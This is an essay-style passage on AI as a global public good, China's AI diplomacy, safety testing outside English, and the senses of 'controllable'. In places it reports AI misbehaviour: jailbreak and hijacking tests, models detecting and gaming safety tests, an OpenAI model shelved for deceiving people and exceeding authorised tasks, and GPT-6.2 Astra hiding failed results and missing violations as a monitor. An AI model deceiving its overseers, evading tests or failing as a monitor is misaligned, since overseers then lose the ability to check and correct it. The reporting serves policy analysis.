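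Developing countries are the main audience. According to Yao, 143 states sponsored or supported Resolution 78/311. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, attributes the appeal to China's offer to protect countries from being excluded from an AI-driven economy. She thinks this offer matters more to countries without frontier laboratories, which make up most of the world. Her comments appear in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a July 2026 collection of expert comments. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China adds that many of these countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not help write.

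Support for a resolution is a weak sign of deeper agreement, since a government gives up almost nothing by offering it. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) found that developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars but had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic programme or backed its new institutions. This finding dates from May, two months before WAICO was founded. Schaefer was still waiting for a broader range of countries to join before calling the effort a success.

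### Two readings and a test

Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, takes a critical view of China's diplomacy in this essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Basu argues that Beijing once sought influence abroad mainly by exporting equipment, and now also wants to reshape the norms and institutions that govern AI. In his account, the two efforts support each other, because infrastructure and training increase China's material power while its diplomacy at the United Nations makes state control of AI look legitimate. Basu doesn't discuss the phrase "public good", but on this view it would be a flattering description of China's pursuit of influence.

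The evidence for this reading is stronger for infrastructure than for AI models. Basu points out that Huawei and other Chinese companies already hold critical positions in several developing countries' AI infrastructure, which gives Beijing leverage. The claim about models is only that a Chinese company's language model "might" censor content, for example about the right to protest, wherever people use it. With open-weight models, the risk depends largely on the recipient's technical skills. According to Yao, a Ugandan team built a model for 31 of the country's languages on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A team with those skills can also look for censorship and train some of it away, though it may not find all of it. A ministry that only buys access to a finished service can do much less.

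Yao's team gives the sympathetic reading, which is that a few countries and companies hold most of the world's computing power, data and models, and China is turning AI into something that more countries can use and adapt. The team works for a centre whose stated purpose is to deliver such goods, so it is close to describing its own work. But it is open about the benefits to China. It calls open-source ecosystems "a core advantage for Chinese enterprises going global", and it expects infrastructure projects to bring China's interests and those of developing countries closer together. It also concedes that some of the projects will have to run for longer before it is clear whether they work.

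On paper, Yao's team would accept the good from a rival. It wants China's projects to be open to every willing country, without clauses requiring partners to cut ties with another country's technology. This is advice about what China should do, and only the contracts could show whether Chinese suppliers follow it. The team is less generous towards American open models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, as Alibaba does with Qwen, so if publishing weights supplies a public good, Llama was one too. But the report's account of open models presents Llama as the competitor that Qwen overtook in downloads and replaced in Singapore's national AI programme.

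Costigan raises the harder case of Taiwan, which is developing its own language model, trained on local government data and minority languages, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not erode the cultural uniqueness of nations, and a Taiwanese model would seem to serve that aim. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project, though this is a prediction. Taiwan is also an unusually severe test, because Beijing regards it as part of China. Even if Beijing didn't support the Taiwanese model, that wouldn't show that it would object to a Kenyan model, or to an American one in Kenya.

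Basu partly passes the test. The essay acknowledges that Chinese capacity-building offers "important developmental opportunities" and that Chinese equipment is often cheaper and more efficient to deploy than Western alternatives. Basu also criticizes American policy and wants developing countries to be free to deal with both powers. Basu objects to the norms that come with Chinese supply. The essay notes that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies, but treats this as much less of a problem. Readers who share those values will find the difference in treatment reasonable, but Yao's team might call it a double standard.

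Whether a government would welcome a public good from a rival is a fair test of its sincerity only if the good is the same whoever supplies it. Chinese and American cyclone warnings serve the same purpose, and a forecaster in the Solomon Islands is better off with both, so a government that objected to its rival's warnings would be defending its own role as a supplier. AI is different because a language model's developer makes choices that affect what the model tells people, and the supplier of a cloud service may be able to cut it off. A government can therefore refuse a rival's models or cloud services and still care sincerely about access to AI.

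American officials currently make no claim that the test could discredit. At the New Delhi summit, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the administration wants "to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. That is a sales target, and a rival's product doesn't help to meet it.

*Ai for the common good* (2026), an essay by the University College Dublin sociologist Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, defines a common good by who owns it and who can use it. Paraná argues that advanced models draw on publicly funded science and the work of countless people, yet a few companies control them. Computing capacity, datasets and general-purpose models could therefore have public, cooperative or multilateral support. Any country or group of countries could supply such a good. Paraná would judge both China and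 the United States by how far they help other countries shape the technology for themselves.

For recipient countries, a practical version of the test is whether they can change supplier. Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance for Beijing "to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". Dependency on the models themselves looks fairly loose so far. Singapore's programme had built on Llama before it moved to Qwen, and it could presumably move again. Cambodia may find it harder to switch, because a company there runs a cloud for government departments, regulators and banks on Huawei's system, and replacing it would mean moving their data and retraining their staff.

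## What "safe and reliable" requires

A health ministry needs to know whether an AI system works in its own clinics, even if it may be able to change suppliers later. A model that passes every test in English can fail in the languages that nurses and patients speak. This matters for the second premise of the argument for AI as a global public good, which is that the benefits will reach everyone only if AI systems are safe, reliable and controllable. Controllability is covered in *What "controllable" means, and who does the controlling*.

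### Three qualities and a midwife's assistant

A system is *safe* if it does not cause unacceptable harm, *secure* if it withstands attack, and *reliable* if it performs as expected where people use it. A chatbot that refuses every medical question may be safe but useless to a nurse. Safety often depends on security, since a good diagnostic program stops being safe once an intruder can alter its instructions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a ChinAI newsletter issue about tests by a Chinese state institute, translates it as "safety/security".

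The word "unacceptable" leaves room for judgement. Patients accept operations that kill a few people in every thousand if the disease would kill more. Whether a system's harms seem acceptable likewise depends on what people would do without it.

A medical assistant can be dependable in English but not in Swahili. Developers have built one for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a tablet without an internet connection. The system, its medical documents and its tests are all in English, but the clinics work in Swahili. *MAM-AI* (2026), the developers' own account, treats testing in Swahili as a prerequisite for use in the field. The developers also timed the system on one expensive tablet, not on the cheaper devices that clinics would probably have. Other AI models scored its answers, and no nurse or midwife has yet tried it on real cases.

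The same software could be reliable in a London clinic and unreliable in Zanzibar. Whether it is unsafe there depends on how it fails. If a midwife asks a question in Swahili and gets gibberish, she will probably ignore it and phone a doctor, but if she gets a fluent answer with the wrong dose, she may give the patient that dose.

### Medical answers outside English

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of failure in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, each in English and Hausa. In one, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. Stopping would encourage drug-resistant infection. Of the six models that answered, five were small enough to run offline on ordinary computers, and the sixth was a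 frontier model accessed over the internet. Two fluent Hausa speakers compared all 128 usable answers with Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. A correct answer scored 2, a partial one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0, and a harmful one −1.

The small models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Two of the small models had extra medical training, but it gave them no advantage in Hausa. One of these two returned no answer to most Hausa questions, and a general-purpose model sometimes replied in Swahili, an unrelated language. The sample is small, with one frontier model and one African language. The second rater gave the small models a slightly higher Hausa average, 0.18, but both raters scored them far below the frontier model.

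The raters often disagreed about what counted as harm. Nearly all of the 22 disputed answers were garbled or evasive replies to an emergency, such as a child too ill to drink. One rater called these harmful because the family would not learn that the child needed a hospital, while the other saw nothing harmful in the text itself. The researchers decided that failing to pass on an urgent warning is a harm, which is sensible if someone is relying on the answer. Under that rule, an unreliable system can be unsafe even if it gives no bad advice, and 25% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. The raw ratings gave 38% for Hausa and 5% for English.

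Large models did much better in Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers. Medical experts scored a sample of answers from five models and from local doctors and nurses on eleven measures, each out of 5. When the questions were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, four of the models lost an average of 0.15 points and still scored higher than the clinicians. The fifth, a specialised medical model, produced nothing usable. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, and a clinician's cost $3.80 or more.

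These results don't show that patients would do better. The experts seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones, and nobody tracked what health workers did with the advice. Still, it is fairer to compare the models with clinicians than with perfection, since a health worker in a remote district may have no doctor to ask.

Harmful answers also occur in English. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, researchers judged 276 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini about managing diabetes during the fast. They found harmful or contradictory advice in 13.8% of the Arabic answers and 8.0% of the English ones. Language had no statistically significant effect overall, and ChatGPT did worse in English than in Arabic.

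Together these studies suggest that the largest models can handle less-resourced languages, but many small models cannot yet. This makes the AI divide harder to close, because clinics with poor connections and little money are the most likely to depend on small models.

### Safeguards outside English

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training can also be less effective in languages other than English. Nine government bodies, including those of Singapore, Kenya, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested two open-weight models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave an acceptable response 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. Protection was weakest against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts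 written to get round a model's safeguards. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. The testers ran the tests only once in most languages, and both models were already old by 2026.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested newer models in ten African languages, with safe and unsafe requests set in local situations. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers out of 100. Some of the results were:

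| Model | Developer | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI (US) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google (US) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google (US) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google (US) | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Alibaba (China) | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta (US) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

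An OpenAI judge may give higher scores to an OpenAI model, but that could not explain the gap between Google's models. Size seems to matter more than country of origin here. The small Chinese model scored 42 points lower in other languages than in English, and the small American model that ranked last scored 44 points lower.

The last column helps to explain the others. Azime and colleagues found that the weaker models often failed to help with dangerous requests only because their answers were broken or incomplete. A tester who counted every unhelpful answer as a refusal would overrate these models' safety. People asking harmless questions would also get broken or incomplete answers.

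Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a model reads a request, it turns the words into long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, E, is a direction that other researchers have linked to refusal. They calculated the same difference, L, for requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

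R = 100 × (L · E) / (E · E)

Each dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. R is 100 if a harmful Swahili request moves the model as far in the refusal direction as a harmful English one does. It is 0 if the request doesn't move the model in that direction, and negative if it moves the model the opposite way. R was below 10 for nearly every pair of model and language. For Swahili, it was 27 in Llama but −7 in Mistral.

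So these models may detect that a Swahili request is about poison without linking it to the refusal behavior they learned in English. The measurement is indirect, since a model might still refuse through some other mechanism. But it fits the small models' low scores in *AfriGuard*, and suggests that developers can't assume safety training in one language will carry over to others.

### Safety as a public good in its own right

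A dependable assistant in Zanzibar mainly protects patients there. Some dangers of AI reach much further, which has led to a separate argument that safety itself is a global public good.

An early statement of it came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice in September 2024, the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' announcement, lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao as attending. Xue Lan also attended, two years before he co-wrote the *People's Daily* article that calls safety an international public good.

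Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduces the scientists' reasoning. Malicious use of advanced AI, or a loss of human control over it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Because the risks are global, states should treat safety as a global public good and govern the risks together. The scientists made three proposals:

1. An international body should bring national safety authorities together and see that states adopt minimum measures, such as registering advanced models.
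2. Developers should have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed "red lines", for example by copying themselves without permission or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.
3. Independent funds should pay for research on safety and on ways of checking other states' claims, and should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

The public-good thesis is right about the result the scientists want, a low risk of catastrophe, because this protects every country at once. The inspectors and computers needed to achieve it are still rival, meaning that one country's use of them leaves less for others. But the thesis doesn't cover every kind of safety. For example, a fund could do a great deal to prevent global catastrophes without making any AI medical assistant work in Swahili.

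In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and elsewhere see three difficulties. One is that a shared duty can let the companies and states with the most dangerous systems escape blame. The Venice proposals partly avoid this by requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe, whatever other countries do.

A second difficulty is that safety research overlaps with work that makes AI more capable, which gives states a reason to withhold results. Companies can also exploit the overlap by presenting ordinary improvements as safety work. Blomquist and colleagues think access controls, shutdown mechanisms and incident procedures are easier to separate from capability work. States could share these first, and pass on more sensitive results through intermediaries that both sides trust.

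Safety rules that slow the spread of AI could also be unfair to poorer countries, which did little to create the risk but could lose a chance to develop. Climate negotiators responded to the same complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives all states duties, but not equal ones. A similar AI agreement might require frontier developers to run expensive tests, and countries that use their models to do only basic monitoring.

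Discovering a new safety method depends on the best effort, since only one laboratory has to succeed. Applying the method is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a single careless developer could still cause a disaster. The weakest link is the least careful developer among those with systems powerful enough to do great harm. A small company with a weak model may take no precautions and endanger only its own customers.

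Making AI safe takes separate work in each language, and that language's speakers get most of the benefit. The best English safeguards did little for the small models in Hausa or Twi, and a failure in Twi doesn't make the same model less safe in English.

### How far current systems meet the condition

Government institutes have begun to test American and Chinese models on the same tasks. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) are mixed:

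- GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.
- None of 31 publicly known attacks *hijacked* it, which means tricking a model through text hidden in something like an email. Against attacks that a program tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models and less long than closed American ones.

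The set-up affects how far these results can be read as a comparison between countries. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the filters that companies run around a model. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its online service. This is a fair test of what somebody who downloads GLM-5.2 can do with it, but not of Z.ai's service. Some of the difference in results comes from comparing open models with closed ones. *Open-weight models: wide access against control* covers the risks of releasing weights.

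Weaker safeguards also matter less on a less capable model. Later that month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full ability, so the test compares how much damage the models could do, not how well they refuse.

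For a long time such institutes looked mostly at American systems. A former State Department official points out in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the British institute, founded in 2023. The official also asserts that American developers test rigorously and publish extensively, while Chinese developers do neither. There is support for the claim about publication. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though there was no matching count for American companies.

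The claim about testing is harder to support, because Chinese companies may test without publishing. Other organizations in China also test their models. The state institute CAICT evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found serious risks, but ChinAI notes that the institute withheld the names behind most of its results. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Beijing group found DeepSeek's latest model safer than its predecessors but still flawed. A foreign buyer can learn almost nothing from results that, unlike this one, are anonymous.

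American developers' models also fall short, sometimes by their own standards. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had missed company standards in tests of *alignment*, or whether a system does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision shows that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes hold a model back. But OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and a rival with lower standards could have released the same model.

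Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which weakens all such tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American ones. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Bengio, gives the same warning about models in general. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks.

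### Do the benefits depend on safety?

If no current system is fully safe, the premise that AI must be safe before it can do widespread good is false when read literally, because people already benefit from AI. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, though not all of them benefit. The Rwandan study is more specific evidence that imperfect systems can help, since the models made mistakes and still outscored the local clinicians.

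A better version of the premise concerns who bears the risk. Suppose that one country can release a system that will bring it a gain of 10. There is a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world 5,000, which falls equally on 100 countries. The expected loss is 1% of 5,000, or 50. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Releasing country | Other 99 countries together | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10 | 0 | 10 |
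| Expected loss | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| Balance | +9.5 | −49.5 | −40 |

The releasing country benefits from the release, so it proceeds, although the world loses four times what that country gains. Its share of the damage from an accident would be 50, so it would accept any risk up to 20%. For the world as a whole, the release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.2%. The country's limit is a hundred times the world's because it bears a hundredth of the damage.

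If all 100 countries reason this way and release similar systems, each gains 10. But with 100 separate chances of 1%, the world can expect about one accident, which costs each country 50 and leaves it 40 worse off overall. Making the releasing country pay for the damage would correct its incentives, but only if it could pay the full 5,000.

A supporter of early release could change the numbers in the example. If people in the other countries gained 45 from using the system, the total gain would be 55, and releasing it would be worth the risk. The example also doesn't apply to a medical assistant whose mistakes harm only its own patients. In that case the health ministry is responsible for both the gain and the loss, and it can reasonably accept a flawed system if the alternative is no doctor. The reply works for systems that could do great damage across borders, such as one that helps criminals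 attack foreign power grids.

The premise still holds in a narrower form. The benefits of AI can exceed its harms for everyone only if the risk of very large shared losses is low enough, and a developer or state acting alone will tend to accept too much risk. For reliability, the original "only if" is nearly true, because people get little from a system that garbles their language. Even then, a go-between can help, such as a Zanzibari nurse who reads English.

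To be 95% confident that the risk of an ordinary, reproducible error is below 0.2%, testers would need about 1,500 independent trials without a failure. They cannot run such trials for a global catastrophe, and a test's result may be invalid if the model detects that it is being tested. The Venice scientists concede that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. For the most advanced systems, they want developers to submit a *safety case*, a reasoned argument from the system's design that the chance of harm is low, as engineers in other dangerous industries already do.

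## What "controllable" means, and who does the controlling

One meaning of "controllable", the last word of the Chinese government's formula, is that somebody can stop an AI system if it goes wrong. An engineer who writes a safety case for the system has to show this, among other things. But an official in Beijing who calls a system controllable may instead mean that foreign spies can't break into it, that no foreign company can cut off its supply, or that it won't criticise the Communist Party.

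### Four senses of one word

The Chinese word is *kekong* (可控), literally "can be controlled". Like the English word, it leaves out who does the controlling. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, observes that "control" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy but that its meaning varies widely. It has at least four senses:

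1. People can direct, correct and stop the system.
2. Intruders cannot take it over or steal from it.
3. The country does not depend on foreign suppliers for it.
4. The authorities can decide what it tells people.

A system can be controllable in one sense but not in another. An imported hospital scanner with a working off switch is controllable in the first sense but not the third. A chatbot that a Chinese company trains on Chinese chips is controllable in the third sense, even if its engineers cannot predict what it will do. If it also avoids every banned political topic, it will satisfy a censor, but it may still recommend the wrong dose to a patient.

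The senses of "controllable" can also conflict. A remote off switch helps with the first sense because it lets a supplier shut down a faulty system quickly. But an intruder might find the switch, and a foreign government might order the supplier to use it.

Other governments want control in the third sense too. Britain's technology secretary, as quoted in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, describes AI sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence to gain "greater control and greater leverage". The British version is milder than the Chinese one. Britain accepts foreign technology and investment, and aims to become a partner that others cannot easily do without.

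### From bank computers to AI

The phrase "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) became prominent in rules for ordinary computers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how far US agencies relied on American technology companies for spying. The next year China's banking regulator told banks to raise the share of "secure and controllable" technology in their systems to about 75% by 2019. Foreign companies and governments protested, particularly over a demand for suppliers' source code, and the regulator suspended the rules in 2015. The National Security Law kept the phrase that year, but the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 called for "secure and trustworthy" products instead.

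These rules conflated the second and third senses. Buying Chinese equipment seemed safer because a foreign supplier might have hidden a way into its products. That inference is weak, because a foreign spy could find a flaw in a Chinese router. A 2018 national standard was more precise, defining a "secure and controllable" product as one that leaves customers in control of their data, the product itself and their choice of supplier. A product could meet or fail that definition whatever its country of origin.

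By 2017 the government had applied the word to AI, in a national development plan that called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that the context suggested party leaders were thinking of national security and sovereign control, not whether the systems themselves behaved safely. He adds that China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to evaluate the security of their algorithms. The evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive content and breaches of citizens' economic and social rights, so they mostly concerned the fourth sense.

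Scientists and scholars brought the idea of human control to the leadership. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". The same year Gao Wen, the computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a paper on AI systems that improve themselves. Gao and his co-authors argued that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

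Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 repeated the committee's words about human control, which until then had appeared only in one ministry's non-binding norms. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's leaders, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan points out that this call appears in a passage on disasters and public health threats, while concerns about AI-generated content appear in another section. By then the leaders seem to have been treating the first and fourth senses of "controllable" as separate problems.

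### "Loss of control" in the Shanghai speech

Near the end of his July 2026 speech, Xi spoke of *fangfan shikong de cuoshi* (防范失控的措施), "measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. At a Politburo session in January, he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general.

The Chinese sentence is a little stronger than the official English translation. Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve these measures. In the translation, people should "constantly refine" them, with no link to the speed of progress.

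*Shikong* can describe a skidding car or an epidemic that is out of control. On its own, the word could refer to a system that escapes human direction or to a technology whose effects on society the government can no longer manage. The first reading is more likely because Xi had said earlier in the speech that AI must always stay under human control. Arcesati also thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that go wrong.

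Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" supports the same reading. *Neisheng* (内生) means "arising from within" and *yansheng* (衍生) means "derived". He gave no examples, but a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it would be an inherent risk, and people using a properly working model to commit fraud would be a secondary one. Arcesati takes the distinction as a hint that Xi may worry about flaws in how models are made. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the fear of AI safety researchers abroad that a very capable system could have aims of its own.

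The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that suggests a wider idea of control, which includes preserving human judgement and power. By that standard, doctors who accept every answer an AI gives without thinking have lost control, even if all the answers are right.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics. In Shanghai, it was the second of Xi's four observations. Lu argues that Chinese officials saw the dangers of the most powerful models as remote while Chinese models lagged, but that China now has such models itself. Officials also have a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers. Lu leaves open whether action will follow. For now, Chinese rules focus on applications and place only modest requirements on the companies that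 build the underlying models.

New duties for those companies would be evidence that the speech mattered, but it would be hard to tell which sense of "control" the duties served. For example, a rule that developers must register every powerful model before release would be equally useful to an official who fears a runaway system and to a censor.

### Trustworthy systems and human oversight

Elsewhere in the speech, Xi said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity", using the word *kexin* (可信), which the Cybersecurity Law used in place of "controllable". In English, "trustworthy" is the usual word in UN resolutions and in the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. Those principles cover human rights, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The G20, a group of large economies that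 includes China and the United States, endorsed principles drawn from them the same year.

"Controllable" means that somebody has power over a system, while "trustworthy" means that people have good reason to rely on it. A police surveillance system that obeys every order is fully controllable, but the people it watches may have no reason to trust it. Airline passengers can reasonably trust an autopilot even though they can't control it.

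*Human oversight* is narrower than either. It means that a person watches a system at work and can overrule it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand the output, disregard it and interrupt the system. In the table, "controllable" has only its first sense:

| | Controllable | Trustworthy | Under human oversight |
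|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build a system that accepts correction and can be stopped | Also limit bias, protect privacy and disclose known faults | Give supervisors clear output and a way to overrule it |
| Operator | Keep the means and the authority to intervene | Tell people when AI is involved, and answer for the results | Assign trained staff with enough time to check |
| State | Be able to order a shutdown and handle the emergency | Protect rights and hear complaints | Decide which decisions need a person |
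| Evidence | Drills in which staff stop the system and carry on without it | Independent audits and a record of how operators settled complaints | Figures for how many errors supervisors catch |

Evidence of oversight is the easiest to fake, since a signature on a form proves only that somebody signed it. Suppose a hospital mixes 100 answers it knows are wrong into the AI answers its doctors review in a month. The paperwork would look the same whether the doctors caught 95 of them or 5, but if they caught only 5, they would be approving whatever the system produces instead of overseeing it.

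A successful drill is good evidence that operators can control the current system. It is weak evidence about a more capable successor, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The political senses of "controllable" require different evidence. To check for foreign dependence, an official would list the suppliers and ask what would happen if each one left.

### A Kenyan hospital, a Chinese model and an American cloud

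Suppose a hospital in Kisumu, in western Kenya, downloads a Chinese company's open-weight model and runs it on servers that it rents from an American cloud company. Doctors use the model to summarise patients' records and suggest treatments. Six parties have some claim to control it:

| | Change the model | Inspect its use | Censor its answers | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes, with skilled staff | Yes | Yes, with a filter | Yes |
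| Chinese developer | Future versions only | No | Only by training, before release | No |
| Chinese government | Future versions only, through rules for the developer | No | Only through those rules | No |
| American cloud company | Technically, but the contract would normally forbid it | Likewise | Likewise | Yes, by closing the account |
| US government | No | By demanding data from the cloud company | No | By barring the company from serving the hospital |
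| Kenyan government | By ordering the hospital to | By ordering the hospital to | By ordering the hospital to | By ordering the hospital to |

The hospital has more powers over the system than anyone else. In the first sense of "controllable", the hospital can control the system, but the developer can't control it at all. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copy in Kisumu.

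In the third sense, nobody in Kenya can control the system. The model is Chinese and the servers belong to an American company. The US government could end the service, for instance through sanctions or new export rules, even if the hospital had done nothing wrong. The Chinese government could not interfere with the running copy, but it could stop the developer from publishing the next version. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models.

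The censorship column is less reassuring than it looks, because the hospital can add its own filters but the developer's choices about censorship are already in the model's weights. Those choices would seldom matter in a hospital, though they might affect the answer to a question about the history of an epidemic in China. The section *What the public-good framing leaves out* covers censorship and rights.

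People within "the hospital" also differ in how much control they have. At two in the morning, a nurse who notices wrong doses can close a window on her screen, but if the records system consults the model automatically, only a technician can stop it. If the technician needs four hours to arrive, a system that handles 60 records an hour will process 240 more. The off switch is useful only if the staff can work without the model, so a hospital that has dismissed its records clerks may not dare to use it.

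Suppose the hospital uses the developer's own online service instead. The developer can change the model overnight, read the questions, filter the answers and close the account, and the Chinese government can order it to do any of these things. The hospital controls only whether it keeps using the service. Under the Chinese standard of 2018, controllability depends on whether the customer is in charge of its data, the product and the choice of supplier. By that standard, the Chinese model is more controllable on an American cloud than on its developer's servers.

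The hospital could end the cloud company's control by buying its own machines, if it could afford them and find people to maintain them. For a country with few engineers, independence from foreign companies can mean less control in the first sense, because staff can't easily correct a system that none of them understands.

### Britain's call and the Manchester Compact

Governments that disagree about most other questions about AI have begun to use nearly the same words about human control. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Xi had said nearly the same in July.

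Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office sets out four guardrails for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
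4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham acted after the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to warn him that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They were most concerned about AI that builds its own successors, which Gao had written about five years earlier. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The more of this work AI does, the fewer people will know enough about a new model to notice a problem and step in.

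Developers can use AI to monitor other AI, but the institute found weaknesses in this approach too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. As a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts, and this rose to 51% when it could also read the reasoning of the model it was checking.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the presidents of the two leading AI powers, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met in Shenzhen in November and, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) quote Bessent in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

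### Does it matter who is in control?

A sceptic would reply that such agreements are easy to reach because they don't specify who is in control. Neither side has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that a general approved the whole system a year earlier.

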